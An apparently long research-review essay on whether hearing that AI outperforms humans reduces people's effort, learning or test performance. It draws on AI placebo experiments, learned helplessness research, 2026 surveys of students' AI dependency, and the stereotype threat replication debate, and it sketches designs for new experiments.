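How people rank AI's work against human work does not explain why the slogan and story experiments disagree, because people thought less of AI's work in both. The experiments differed in who wrote the human alternative and in why participants were writing. Another survey taker's story is mainly something to compare one's own with, whereas a professional's slogan may suggest that the campaign has a use for human ideas. Writing a story from an outline is an exercise for its own sake, but a slogan is a contribution to a campaign that already has three slogans and could get many more from a machine.

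In terms of expectancy-value theory, the label may raise expectancy while lowering value. Suppose someone's confidence that they could write a decent slogan rises from 0.50 to 0.55 when they see that their rival is a machine, while the value they place on contributing falls from 10 to 8. Their motivation, the product of the two, falls from 5 to 4.4 even though they feel more capable. This might reconcile the two teams' results, but neither team measured both quantities.

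Interviews with programming students suggest that AI makes some people see their effort as worth less. In *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026), five students in introductory courses described their effort this way because classmates could use AI, whether or not they used it themselves. One said that AI "devalues the content that people are actually making". Another complained that others could get a higher grade for less work, and felt drawn towards using AI as a result. Two of the five were frustrated but still preferred to work alone. These students were competing for grades, so their situation differs from hearing a public claim about AI. For other students in the interviews, AI was mainly a quicker way to reach a goal they already had.

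The kind of effort also matters. Readers who put in effort to find out how a story ends get the ending whoever wrote it, but people who volunteer a slogan get only the feeling of having contributed, which the presence of a machine may spoil. Marta might read a machine-translated novel to the end as eagerly as any other and still see less reason to translate one herself.

### When people think an AI is helping them

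Some computer scientists have looked for a placebo effect in AI by telling people that an AI is assisting them when there is none. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) describes two online experiments in which Kosch and colleagues told some participants that an AI was adapting a word puzzle to them. Participants who heard that the AI was reading their bodily signals thought they had done better than those who expected no help, but their error rate was no different.

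Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, went further and tried describing the AI negatively. They attached electrodes to the fingers of 66 people, showed them a letter for a twentieth of a second, and had them press a key to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, they had seen. An on-screen message said that an AI was adjusting the pace to the person's stress during one half of the session and that the AI was off during the other half, but the pace was random throughout.

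Before starting, some participants read that the system was reliable and had improved other people's performance. The rest read that it was unreliable and risky and had made people perform worse.

People did slightly better when they thought the AI was on, and the description of the AI made no detectable difference. With the AI supposedly active, they answered in 604 milliseconds on average, compared with 611, and got 90.1% of the letters right, compared with 89.4%, a gain of one or two correct answers in 200. Their own estimates of the gain, made before and after the task, averaged about 13 extra correct answers. Practice improved speed more than the supposed AI did, with participants answering 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

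There is also a reason to doubt that expectation caused the gain. When the researchers revealed the trick, 27 of 64 people said they had believed it, 27 said they had partly believed it and 10 said they had not. The pattern held in all three groups, but a placebo should work poorly on people who don't believe in it. Some people may have believed the trick and denied it afterwards, or the word "active" on the screen may have made them concentrate. The effect is so small that it could also be due to chance.

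In the newest test, *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (von Felten, Müller and Schöning, 2026), 28 students clicked on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In some rounds the researchers told them that a predictive AI was smoothing the cursor's path, and in others that an AI was steering by signals from a sensor under the left hand, which in fact measured nothing. The students expected to do better with either AI, but their speed, accuracy and ratings of how hard the work was did not change.

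The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Von Felten and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect a medium effect, so they would probably have missed a gain as small as the one Kloft and colleagues reported. The participants also differed. Nearly all of von Felten and colleagues' students were from technical fields, whereas Kloft and colleagues excluded people with a computer science background.

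These participants were told that an AI was on their side, much like the people in the robot contest whose chance of winning rose with the robot's score. None were told that it was better than they were, so the experiments provide little evidence about discouragement. They provide better evidence of how easily a few sentences can change what people believe about AI.

### How much a sentence can change

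Kloft and colleagues expected their hostile description to produce a nocebo effect, in which people do worse because they expect to, but participants still expected the AI to help. The team then gave the same description to 90 more people online and asked only what they expected. Half had to answer questions about the text correctly before they could continue. Having to take in the description weakened this group's optimism. They still expected to be faster and do better overall with the AI, but they no longer expected to give more correct answers.

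Warnings about AI's progress can have just as little effect. In a March 2024 survey experiment described by UC Merced, the political scientist Anil Menon and a co-author, Zhang, told some Americans that AI capable of threatening jobs would arrive in 2026, and others that it would arrive in 2030 or 2060. Those told 2026 were not significantly more alarmed than those told 2060. Menon called people's beliefs about the risks of automation "stubborn".

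So rewording a single headline would probably change few people's effort, because it would change few people's beliefs. But years of news and advertising are a likely source of the faith in AI that participants brought to the letter experiment. If so, many claims about AI can together have a large effect even if each one has almost none, and an experiment that adds one more paragraph would miss most of that effect.

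### The experiment nobody has published

No published experiment appears to have told randomly chosen people that AI is better than humans at a task and then measured how hard they worked at it or how much they learned. The closest studies used a different message or measured a different outcome. In 2025, Monica Gamez-Djokic, Adam Waytz and Maryam Kouchaki found that reminders of the threat from automation led science students and graphic designers to develop their creative abilities. That research used a message about careers and measured which skill people chose, not how hard they would work at a skill after hearing that AI is better at it.

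Fossett and colleagues (2026) registered a randomised online experiment, *Anticipating AI*, that may directly test whether a claim about AI changes effort. It studies beliefs about technological progress and learning decisions, and the researchers planned to finish by the end of September 2026. They have kept the design hidden so that participants cannot look it up, and no results seem to have appeared.

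A simple first step would be to repeat the slogan experiment with an added group that reads that the AI's slogans beat professionals' slogans in a fair test. If people hold back because a capable machine makes their ideas unnecessary, fewer people in this group should offer a slogan than in the group that sees only the AI label.

Learning takes longer to study. Researchers could recruit several thousand beginners in a language and give each of them one of four short texts, after checking that the statements in it were true:

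- AI now translates news articles better than most professionals do.
- AI now helps professionals to translate news articles better.
- The best professionals translate news articles better than almost anyone else.
- Translation software works by learning from large collections of text.

Comparing the students who read about AI beating professionals with those who read about AI helping them would show the effect of framing. The study includes the text about the best professionals because any account of a superior performer, human or machine, might discourage a beginner. The last text makes no comparison and provides a baseline.

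Next the researchers would need to find out whether the text had changed the students' beliefs. They could ask how good students thought AI was, how confident they were of learning to translate and how useful they thought the skill would be. It would be better to ask only half of each group, because the questions themselves can make people think about AI. Without this check, if the researchers found no effect on effort, they could not tell whether the claim was harmless or the students had not believed it.

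The students would then work on hard passages in a supervised room without AI, because at home some of those who had read that AI was better might secretly use it, and the researchers would mistake its work for the students' own. The researchers would measure persistence by how many passages each student skipped and how many optional practice sessions they attended over the following month. They would measure learning with an unaided test at the end of the term.

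The number of students depends on how small an effect the researchers want to be able to detect. A standard rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* between two groups is

people per group = 16 / d²

Reliably detecting a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations takes 400 students per group. For an effect of 0.07, the size of the AI label's influence on meaning, it takes nearly 3,300 per group, or about 13,000 in all. The 13% drop in slogans that Nikolova and colleagues found is about 0.08 standard deviations, which would require at least 2,500 people per group, and they had about 1,800. When a sample is somewhat too small to detect an effect reliably, a statistically significant result tends to overstate that effect, so the real drop may well be smaller.

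Even a study of this size would lack a group that had never heard that AI is superior. By 2026 nearly every student has heard it, including those who would read the neutral text, so the experiment would measure the effect of one more claim. Sending one group a selection of such claims every week for a whole term would be closer to ordinary life. The researchers could also ask students at the start how often they had heard the idea, and check whether the text had more effect on those for whom it was new.

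## Does the message that AI is better teach people that effort is pointless?

Learned helplessness means giving up after learning that one's actions do not affect the outcome. Education researchers have begun to apply the idea to students who depend on AI. It might also apply to people who merely hear that AI is better than they are, but that depends on what the original experiments showed and what the experimenters later decided they had got wrong.

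### Shocks, noise and control

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, divided 24 dogs into three groups of eight. They strapped each dog in two of the groups into a hammock and gave it 64 electric shocks. Dogs in the escape group could end a shock by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the "yoked" group received shocks that lasted just as long on average, but pressing the panel did nothing. The third group received no shocks at this stage.

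A day later the researchers put each dog in a box with a barrier across the middle. Ten seconds after some of the lights went out, a shock came through the floor unless the dog had jumped to the other side. Over ten trials, the yoked dogs failed to escape 7.25 times on average, compared with 2.63 times for the escape group and 2.25 for the untreated dogs. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed at least nine times. A week later, five of those six failed on every trial of a second test.

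The escape and yoked groups had suffered the same amount of shock, so the difference between them came from control. Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did would end a shock, and had carried this lesson into a box where it was false. In their terms, an animal has no control over an outcome when, for everything it could do,

P(outcome | it acts) = P(outcome | it does not act)

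Hiroto (1974), in *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, repeated the design with 96 students and a loud tone. One group could stop the tone by pressing a button, one had a button that did nothing, and one skipped this stage. All three groups then had 18 chances to stop the tone by sliding a knob to the correct side of a box. Students whose button had done nothing failed more than half the time, compared with 13% and 11% for the other two groups. Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that unsolvable puzzles similarly made people worse at solving anagrams afterwards.

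Hiroto also told half the students that success with the knob depended on their skill, and the other half that it was a guessing game whose solution the experimenter controlled. The knob worked the same way for everyone. Students told that it took skill prevented the tone about six times in 18, and those told that it was guessing did so about three times.

Of the classic experiments, Hiroto's comes closest to testing a superiority claim, because a few sentences changed how well people learned. But the students were told that their skill did not matter, whereas people who hear a superiority claim are told that something else has more skill than they do. The wording also had no detectable effect on how often students failed to stop a tone that had already started. And Hiroto recruited only students with extreme views, in either direction, on how much people control what happens to them.

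### Passivity as the default

Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, still held that lack of control caused these effects. In 2016 they reversed that explanation after research on the brain circuits involved. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) summarise the newer account in *From helplessness to controllability*. Prolonged exposure to something unpleasant is enough to make an animal passive, because it strongly activates serotonin-releasing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. If the animal finds an action that ends the exposure, circuits in the front of the brain detect that it has control and inhibit those cells. Passivity is therefore the default, and the animal learns that it has control.

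A second experiment from 1967 fits the newer account well. Some dogs learned to escape shocks in the box before they went into the hammock, where nothing they did stopped the shocks. They pressed the useless panels more than other dogs did, and they escaped normally when they returned to the box. Dogs that had first received uncontrollable shocks in the box did not gain this protection.

Under the old account, a discouraging message about AI might do harm by teaching people a false lesson about effort. Under the new one, it matters more whether the people who hear the message have had enough experience of succeeding through their own actions. A translator with ten years of satisfied clients has had plenty, while a beginner whose every good result came from a machine has had very little.

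The brain research also concerns prolonged distress, which few people would feel when they read that a program translates well. Education researchers who write about helplessness in students usually mean a belief that effort is futile, which they measure with a questionnaire. That belief can harm a student whether or not the brainstem is involved.

### When a better machine takes control away

Being worse than a machine does not by itself make effort pointless. Suppose that Marta, the translation student, scores 60 out of 100 on a test and the machine scores 90. A term of practice would raise her score to 70 and her chance of finishing in the top quarter of the class from 20% to 50%. Without practice, both would stay the same. Her tutor has a €100 prize and could award it in three ways. The table shows what she could expect to win on average under each.

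| What earns the prize | If Marta practises | If she does not | What practice adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the machine | €0 | €0 | €0 |
| Finishing in the top quarter of the class | €50 | €20 | €30 |
| Improving by ten points | €100 | €0 | €100 |

The machine is equally good in all three cases, but Marta lacks control only when she has to beat it. She is then like a yoked dog, because she gets the same result whatever she does. In the third case, she translates for the satisfaction of getting better, and no announcement about AI changes what she gets from practice.

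People still had control in the contests against the robot arm, because every extra point improved their odds. Helplessness therefore cannot explain why they scored slightly lower against faster robots, unless they misunderstood the rules.

Some markets do work like the prize for beating the machine. If clients buy routine translations from whoever is cheapest at a given quality, and a machine is both cheaper and better, practice will not win Marta that work. Hearing that the machine is better may then be useful to her, because she would be right to give up routine translation, just as a yoked dog had no reason to keep pressing a panel that had no effect.

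The harm in Seligman and Maier's experiment came later, when the dogs gave up on escaping shocks that they could have escaped. Marta would be helpless in the same way if the headline led her to stop studying for an exam that she takes without AI, or to stop checking the AI's drafts for mistakes she could catch. Evidence of helplessness therefore has to come from tasks where effort still helps. A drop in the number of people training as translators would not be enough, because many who chose not to train may have judged the market correctly.

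### "Humans cannot compete" and "this model won this test"

People, unlike dogs, ask why they have failed. *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) revised the theory of learned helplessness to account for this. In the revised theory, a person notices that their actions make no difference, decides why, and uses that explanation to predict whether their actions will make a difference in future. Only the prediction that they won't makes the person give up.

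Helplessness lasts longer when people blame a stable cause, such as low ability, than when they blame an unstable one, such as tiredness, which will pass. It also spreads further if the cause is global, meaning that it affects many kinds of task, rather than specific to a few.

"Humans cannot compete with AI" gives a stable and global cause, so if Marta believes it, she has reason to expect failure in everything from contracts to poetry. "This model scored higher than professional translators on a test of news articles" gives a specific cause, which is no reason for her to expect failure with her short stories. The theory therefore predicts that the sweeping claim will do more damage, even when both claims are based on the same test result.

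The distinction between stable and unstable causes is harder to apply. For Abramson and colleagues, an unstable cause was one that might go away, so a person could hope to do better next time. A result for one model in one month is unstable too, but the next model will probably win by more. Narrow wording might limit which tasks Marta gives up on, but it is unlikely to make her think the machine's lead is temporary.

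Abramson and colleagues also distinguished personal from universal helplessness. In their example of universal helplessness, a father can do nothing for a child with incurable leukaemia and knows that nobody else could either. In their example of personal helplessness, a student studies endlessly, fails anyway and decides that they are stupid. Both give up, but only the student thinks less of themselves, because other students pass. People compare themselves with "relevant others", whom they regard as peers, so failing at a problem that only professional mathematicians can solve does not hurt a schoolchild's self-esteem.

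If a machine outperforms every translator, Marta's helplessness against it is universal, and she has no reason to feel stupid. The popular warning that you will lose your job to a person using AI, not to AI itself, may be harder on her self-esteem, since it implies that her peers are coping and she is not. But it also implies that there is a skill she could learn, which the claim that AI beats everyone does not. In expectancy-value terms, the warning threatens her belief that she can succeed but leaves open that someone can.

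An experiment suggests that how people explain a failure affects how well they do afterwards. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* reports that unsolvable problems made people who were not depressed worse at anagrams. Depressed people did much better when they blamed their failure on the difficulty of the problems rather than their own incompetence. Telling students that a machine is exceptionally good might therefore protect some of them by giving them a reason for losing other than their own ability. The experiment did not involve machines, though, and no published study appears to have compared the effects of sweeping and narrow claims about AI.

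### Three surveys of students in 2026

Three surveys published in 2026 asked students about both AI and helplessness. All three used versions of a 14-item helplessness scale, which covers, for example, whether students' results stay the same however hard they study.

Cui and Khan (2026), in *AI dependency and academic motivation in higher education*, questioned students at six Chinese universities that use generative AI in their courses. Ayyildiz (2026), in *Academic self-perceptions and AI use among health professions students*, surveyed future doctors, nurses, dentists, pharmacists and physiotherapists in Türkiye. Yilmaz (2026), in *The psychological mechanisms and behavioral determinants of academic integrity*, surveyed undergraduates in many subjects and focused mainly on cheating.

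| Survey | Students | What they reported about AI | Correlation with helplessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and Khan | 457 | Dependency on AI | 0.58 |
| Ayyildiz | 650 | Frequency of academic use | 0.34 |
| Yilmaz | 1,045 | Frequency of academic use | 0.24 |

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other. Frequency of use accounts for about 6% of the variation in helplessness in Yilmaz's sample and 12% in Ayyildiz's, while dependency accounts for about 34% in Cui and Khan's. The higher figure may partly reflect overlap between the measures, because one item on the dependency scale is about other people saying that the student cannot work or think without AI, which is already close to a statement of helplessness.

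Cui and Khan propose that students can become helpless through success. A student who gets good marks whether or not they think hard has no control over those marks by thinking, which satisfies Seligman and Maier's formula without any failure. In their statistical model, students one standard deviation higher in dependency were 0.61 higher in helplessness, and students one standard deviation higher in helplessness were 0.47 lower in intrinsic motivation, meaning enjoyment of learning for its own sake. Multiplying the two gives

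0.61 × (−0.47) ≈ −0.29

as the link between dependency and motivation that runs through helplessness. This link was somewhat weaker among students who knew more about AI, at −0.22 compared with −0.29 for those who knew less.

The data fit the model, in which dependency is the cause, but they fit two other explanations equally well. If dependency is related to motivation only through helplessness, the correlation between dependency and motivation should equal the product of their correlations with helplessness, which are 0.58 and −0.51. That product is −0.30, and Cui and Khan found a correlation of −0.28. But the same product would appear if students first lost interest in their studies, then came to feel helpless, and then turned to AI, or if helplessness came first and caused both the dependency and the loss of interest. Cui and Khan collected all the answers at one time, so no calculation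 can show which explanation is correct.

The other two researchers instead treated helplessness as a cause of AI use. In Ayyildiz's model, students who doubt their abilities feel helpless, become isolated from classmates and teachers, and so use AI more. After Ayyildiz adjusted for self-doubt and loneliness, helplessness still predicted AI use, but only weakly (coefficients of 0.12 to 0.14). Loneliness was a stronger predictor (0.25 to 0.27), which makes sense if students use chatbots partly to avoid being judged. In Yilmaz's data, helplessness was linked much more closely to a tendency to cheat (0.55) than to AI use.

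Cui and Khan accept that unmotivated students may lean on AI to cope, and that dependency and low motivation may reinforce each other. Some students may also just answer gloomily. Each survey measured everything by self-report in one questionnaire, so a bad week could raise a student's scores on helplessness, loneliness and dependency at once.

Surveying the same students several times during a term would show whether dependency or helplessness rose first. Experiments in which people lose access to AI and then skip more problems are better evidence of which causes which. But those experiments and all three surveys are about using AI. None of the surveys asked students how often they had heard that AI was better than they were, or whether they believed it.

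### Thirteen programming students

Interviews can show how knowing what AI can do leads students to doubt their own effort. *Why Put in This Much Effort?* reports interviews of about half an hour each with 13 engineering students near the end of an introductory programming course in late 2025. The course had about 150 students and allowed some uses of AI. Five of those interviewed felt that classmates' access to AI devalued their work, and six questioned whether programming skill would keep its value. Seven still thought the skill essential, and some of them thought AI had made it more important.

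The 13 students doubted that the assignments were worth the hours, but none described themselves as unable to complete them, as a helpless student might. One, who found coding exciting, said that an AI "could do it in, like, 3 seconds" and called this "kind of demoralizing". The student whose complaint gave the study its title objected to classmates' higher grades. That complaint was about an unfair contest, and the student was not in the position of a dog whose panel does nothing, because their work still affected their grade.

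Students who relied heavily on AI came closer to helplessness. When asked how confident they were that effort would bring good results, one replied, "Like, with AI or without AI?" This student thought they would probably fail the course without AI, yet also said that working alone would make them more likely to succeed. This resembles the helplessness through success that Cui and Khan describe. The students who used AI most were largely new to programming, so their helplessness could also have begun with weak skills.

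Discouragement did not always lead to giving up. Twelve of the 13 students valued learning through effort and also felt drawn to AI, and seven of these kept their use within limits they set themselves. One of the seven, the student who found AI's speed demoralizing, coped by thinking about what they were learning instead of the finished program. The other five used AI in ways they believed were harming their learning. The seven did not seem to value learning more than the five, but they had clearer rules for themselves, such as asking AI to check their work only after a serious attempt.

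A sample of 13 students is useful for discovering what reactions people have, but poor for estimating how common those reactions are. If one student in five had a certain reaction, the chance that at least one of 13 randomly chosen students would have it is 1 − 0.8¹³, or about 95%. But if five of 13 report a reaction, the share among all students could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 68%. That range also assumes random selection, but these students volunteered in return for extra credit after reading an invitation that mentioned AI.

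The interviewer also showed every student a one-minute video of AI writing code before asking about motivation. The video may have made AI seem more important to the students than it had while they were working on their assignments. Showing it to only half of them would have given a first hint of whether it did.

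## Can a stereotype of human inferiority lower performance?

Marta could also translate worse while trying as hard as ever. If an examiner announces that the next test will show whether people can still translate as well as machines, part of her attention might go to what a poor result would mean, and she might make mistakes she would normally catch. Psychologists have proposed that something like this happens to Black students taking tests of intellectual ability and to women taking mathematics tests. Their hypothesis, stereotype threat, is that fear of confirming a negative stereotype about one's group lowers performance.

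### Two descriptions of the same test

Steele and Aronson (1995), in *Stereotype Threat and the Intellectual Test Performance of African Americans*, gave 114 Black and White students at Stanford University half an hour to answer 30 verbal problems. Most came from study guides for the GRE, an American entrance test for graduate schools, and only about 30% of people in earlier samples had answered them correctly. Everyone heard that the test was very difficult. In the diagnostic condition, students also read that it was a "genuine test of your verbal abilities and limitations". In the non-diagnostic condition, they read that the researchers were studying the psychology of solving verbal problems and would not evaluate anyone's ability. A third group read the non-diagnostic description and was encouraged to treat the test as a challenge.

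After the researchers adjusted for earlier scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, Black students who had read the diagnostic description did worse than Black students who had read either of the others, and worse than White students who had read the same description. But the hypothesis requires the description to affect Black students more than White students, and the evidence for that was weak. Chance alone would produce a difference that large nearly one time in five.

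A second experiment, with 40 women in groups of ten, gave a clearer result. Black women who believed the test measured their ability finished about 12 questions, compared with 19 for Black women who did not and 21 for White women. Those who believed it spent 94 seconds on each of the first five questions, while everyone else spent a little over 70.

Steele and Aronson also found an effect when they told students the test did not measure ability but asked some of them to state their race on a form just before it. In a repeat with 20 Black students, those who had stated their race averaged 4.4 correct answers, and the others averaged 7.7.

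Experiments with ten people per group can reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, and few changes of wording have an effect that large. Adjusting for SAT scores makes the comparison more sensitive, but these experiments probably still overestimate any real effect.

### What the SAT adjustment does

In the experiment with 40 women, the Black students' average SAT score was 603 and the White students' was 655. The adjustment estimates how the groups would compare if their SAT scores had been equal. Suppose that every 20 points on the SAT go with one more correct answer on the experiment's test. The researchers would then expect White students to answer 52 / 20 = 2.6 more questions correctly than Black students. If they do, the adjusted difference is zero, even though the actual scores differ by 2.6 questions.

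Heterodox Academy, an organisation that promotes open debate in universities, offers an analogy with the weather in Tampa, Florida, and Nome, Alaska. If you adjust for the temperature difference between the two cities on previous days, the difference on later days disappears.

The adjustment let Steele and Aronson ask whether equally prepared Black and White students do equally well without the threat. Many readers have wrongly concluded that removing the threat closes the racial gap in test scores. Tomeh and Sackett (2022), in *On the Continued Misinterpretation of Stereotype Threat*, checked 94 articles that compared the races' results and found this mistake in 59 of them (63%). An earlier review found it in 91%. Steele and Aronson did not make this mistake, and their results suggest that threat widens a gap that already exists.

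### Worry, working memory and disengagement

The threatened students in these experiments tried as hard as the others. They reported as much effort, guessed no more often and, where the researchers timed them, spent longer on each question. Steele and Aronson concluded that the students were dividing their attention between the questions and what their difficulties might mean. The evidence that anxiety was responsible is mixed. Black students who had stated their race reported more anxiety than those who had not, but the 40 women reported about the same amount whichever description they had read.

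Later researchers explained the effect through working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind while using it. Flore, Mulder and Wicherts (2018) summarise the argument in *The influence of gender stereotype threat on mathematics test scores*. Pushing away thoughts about the stereotype uses up working memory, and hard problems need more of it than easy ones. On an easy test, people may even do better because they want to prove the stereotype wrong. Pennington and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether stereotype threat weakens one part of this process, the ability to hold back automatic responses. They found no sign that it harmed either that ability or women's mathematics performance, according to PsyPost's *Study fails to find any evidence of stereotype threat*.

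Disengagement is a slower process. People can protect their self-esteem by deciding that a test is a poor measure of them. *What are the consequences of stereotype threat?* describes a study by Lesko and Corpus in which women who cared a lot about mathematics were more likely to discount a test in this way under threat. Steele and Aronson expected that students who face the threat for years may stop treating school achievement as part of who they are, and then lose interest and put in less effort.

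If a claim that AI is superior made Marta practise less, only disengagement could explain it, because worry and an overloaded memory affect people who are trying. In expectancy-value terms, she would value being a translator less, though she might still think she could become one.

Steele and Aronson doubted that low expectations caused the drop in scores. In one experiment, the experimenter asked about 40 students for their SAT scores, then told each one that they should have little trouble with the test, or that they would have trouble, or made no remark. The remarks had no detectable effect, though with six or seven students in each group, even a large effect could have gone undetected. But the students who heard the encouraging remark scored lowest, the opposite of what should happen if discouragement alone lowered scores.

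### Larger experiments

By 2016 researchers had pooled the experiments on women and mathematics several times and found average effects of 0.24 to 0.48 standard deviations. These averages are too high if journals prefer to publish experiments that find an effect. Flore and colleagues avoided this problem with a registered report, in which a journal commits to publishing a study before anyone knows the result.

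Flore and colleagues tested 2,064 Dutch pupils aged 13 and 14. They chose high achievers and had boys and girls take the test together, because earlier research suggested that both would strengthen the effect. Some pupils received an explicit message about the stereotype, and others a message that contradicted it. The researchers found no detectable difference in the girls' scores, and no effect that depended on how hard the test was, how anxious the girls were about mathematics, or how strongly they identified with the subject or with being female.

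One simple remedy proposed for stereotype threat is to ask for students' gender after an exam instead of before it. Two researchers had argued that making this change to an American calculus exam would let nearly 5,000 more women a year earn college credit. Inglis and O'Hagan (2022), in *Stereotype threat, gender and mathematics attainment*, tried it in a British mathematics competition for schools and found no evidence that it helped.

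Shewach, Sackett and Quint pooled 212 experiments with more than 10,000 adults to measure how much stereotype threat matters in exams with real consequences. Tomeh and Sackett report that members of stereotyped groups scored 0.31 standard deviations lower under threat across all the experiments, but only 0.14 lower in those that resembled real exams. Correcting for publication bias reduced the estimate further. Blatant messages, such as telling women that they usually do worse than men, had more effect than subtle ones, but people seldom hear such messages before a real exam. In Dolan (2019), *Largest meta-analysis to date suggests the effects of stereotype threat*, Shewach describes the effect on high-stakes tests as between "negligible" and "small". Fewer than one in ten of the experiments gave participants an incentive to do well, so even the realistic ones lacked much of an exam's pressure.

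*Protocol for a meta-analysis of stereotype threat in African Americans* (2024) counts 181 effects in that analysis, of which only 78 were statistically significant. Small experiments often miss real effects, so the nonsignificant results do not show that the effect is absent. But if there were no effect and no selective publication, only about nine would have been significant. The true effect is therefore probably above zero in some settings, or researchers left a great many failures unpublished.

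Johns, Schmader and Martens (2005) found that women did worse on a mathematics test when they were told it would measure gender differences, and that other instructions removed the effect. In the most direct check of this finding, *Registered Replication Report*, Stoevenbelt, Flore and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in several laboratories with original materials supplied by Schmader. The latest version of the report has nine repetitions and 1,709 participants, according to the Russian commentary *Стереотипы не влияют на женскую успешность в математике?* ("Do stereotypes not affect women's success in mathematics?").

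According to the abstract of an earlier version, which covered eight repetitions and 1,502 participants, the effect among the 822 women was −0.006 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.14). The original estimate, from 45 women, was −0.82. The new interval excludes effects near that size, but it just includes the drop of 0.14 that Shewach's team found in realistic experiments. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that drop would lower a woman's score by about two points.

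### Murphy's defence and the evidence on race

The psychologist Michael Inzlicht (2026) recounts in *Is Stereotype Threat Just Vibes Now?* that a newsletter republished one of his essays in early 2026 under the title "The Downfall of Stereotype Threat". Mary Murphy, who has studied stereotype threat for more than 20 years, objected. She argues in *The Report of Stereotype Threat's Demise Has Been Greatly Exaggerated* that stereotype threat is the experience of worrying that others will see you through a stereotype, and that poor performance is only one possible result. For example, a woman may feel the threat and still do very well on an easy test because she is determined to prove people wrong.

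Murphy thinks a stereotype lowers performance only if people are actively worried about being judged by it, the test matters for their future or identity, and the test is hard enough to push them to their limits. Murphy also thinks stereotypes about women and mathematics have weakened since the 1990s, partly because schools and families took the research seriously.

The replication team concedes that its mathematics tests may have been too easy to produce the effect, although many participants did not finish them. But Flore and colleagues had tested in advance whether test difficulty or how much participants cared about the subject changed the effect, and neither did. Stoevenbelt and Flore (2022) also found that neither changed the size of the effect when they measured both using earlier performance, and suggested that the older findings may have been false positives.

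Murphy's requirement that the test must matter also fits poorly with Shewach's results, in which the effect shrank as conditions became more like those of a real exam. *On the Limits of Contextual Malleability in Cognitive Performance*, a commentary on the 2026 replication, asks supporters of the theory to state in advance when the effect should appear. Otherwise they can explain away any failure by pointing to a missing condition.

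The replications on women and mathematics do not settle whether the effect holds for race. Murphy cites a pooled analysis, accepted for publication, in which the effect on women's mathematics has faded over time but the effect on Black people's test performance seems to persist, though the post gives no effect sizes. Steele and Aronson's experiments were very small, and researchers are now running what Murphy calls perhaps the largest test yet of the effect among Black students. A commenter on Murphy's post offered to bet that a planned multi-laboratory study of race would find an average correlation below 0.10, or about 0.2 standard deviations. Even an effect of that size would matter to a student near a pass mark.

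None of the replications measured slow disengagement. Another commenter, who helped develop the theory, says it was originally about achievement and dropping out of school, and test scores came into it later. The Russian commentary cites a four-year study by Totonchi and colleagues of science students from ethnic minorities. Students who reported more stereotype threat at the start later placed less importance on doing well in science, and their sense of its drawbacks grew faster. The study was not an experiment, so these students may have worried more about stereotypes because they were already struggling.

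### Are humans a stereotyped group?

Stereotype threat can affect performance only when people are aware of belonging to a group, know of a stereotype about that group's ability at the task, face a test that could seem to confirm it, and care about the result. When people compete with AI, some of these conditions hold more fully than others.

Being human is an unusual group identity because everyone in the examination room shares it. Steele and Aronson could bring race to mind with one question on a form, but asking Marta's class to tick "human" would mostly puzzle them. Reading about AI may be a better way to make people think of themselves as human. Simmons reported that it led to higher ratings for distinctively human qualities, which suggests that it makes people think about what they have in common. Marta might also think of herself as one of the human translators, a smaller group with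 more at stake.

Most people have heard that AI is better than humans at something, and Steele and Aronson held that a stereotype can lower performance in people who know it but don't believe it. But many claims of AI superiority praise a machine without calling people incapable. "AI translates news faster than professionals" doesn't imply that translators lack ability, just as people don't think less of an accountant for multiplying more slowly than a calculator. By contrast, "people cannot write anything a machine could not write better" attributes an inability to everyone who writes.

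Stereotype threat requires a test on which a poor result could seem to confirm the stereotype, and this is the hardest requirement for claims about AI to meet. A Black student who struggles with a hard verbal test may fear that others will take the result as evidence for something they only suspect. If a translator already accepts that machines are better at translating contracts, her mistakes in a contract add no new evidence. Threat is more plausible where people still dispute the claim, as with short stories. The theory would then predict the most harm while people and machines are close in ability, and less once the machine's lead is beyond doubt.

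Marta cares how well she translates, which according to the theory makes her more vulnerable. An experienced translator who has built a life around the work would be more vulnerable still. The research on helplessness suggested instead that years of succeeding through her own efforts should protect her. In the Dutch experiment, girls who identified strongly with mathematics were no more affected by threat than other girls.

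Marta also has no human outgroup to judge her. The experimenter in Steele and Aronson's first study was a White man, so Black students could fear the judgement of someone outside their group. In a 1964 experiment by Irwin Katz and colleagues, Black students did better on an IQ test when they expected to be compared with other Black students rather than White students. Marta's tutor and clients are human, so if they think people are inferior to machines, that includes themselves.

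Other people may think a worker is replaceable by AI, but they are human too, so her worry is more about work than about belonging to an inferior group. Steele and Aronson allowed that people can also fear confirming a stereotype in their own eyes, so the lack of an outgroup weakens the comparison with stereotype threat without ruling it out. A group also does not need a long history of stigma to be affected. PsyPost's *White people may dance worse under stereotype threat* reports a significant effect on dancing in one short experiment, in which anxiety did not explain the result.

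### What a direct test would need

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a stereotype of human inferiority to AI lowers people's scores. Two studies address related questions. In *Stereo-Typing*, Williams-Ceci, Zalmanson and colleagues (2025) showed 990 people a chatbot, sometimes with an animation that made it seem to be typing. The animation increased women's belief that men are better at mathematics, apparently because it made the chatbot seem more human. The stereotype was about women, and the researchers reported a change in belief, not in test scores. *High-risk AI system for business?* examines stereotype threat among people using AI agents with human-like characters in education, so its participants used AI directly rather than just hearing a claim about it.

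Researchers would have trouble finding a comparison group, because a stereotype of human inferiority applies to every participant. In Steele and Aronson's experiments, White students took the same test under the same instructions, which helped to separate stereotype threat from ordinary exam nerves. For AI, researchers could instead do as in an experiment with language beginners, and compare a group that expects to be measured against AI with one that expects to be measured against leading professionals and one told only that the study is about problem solving.

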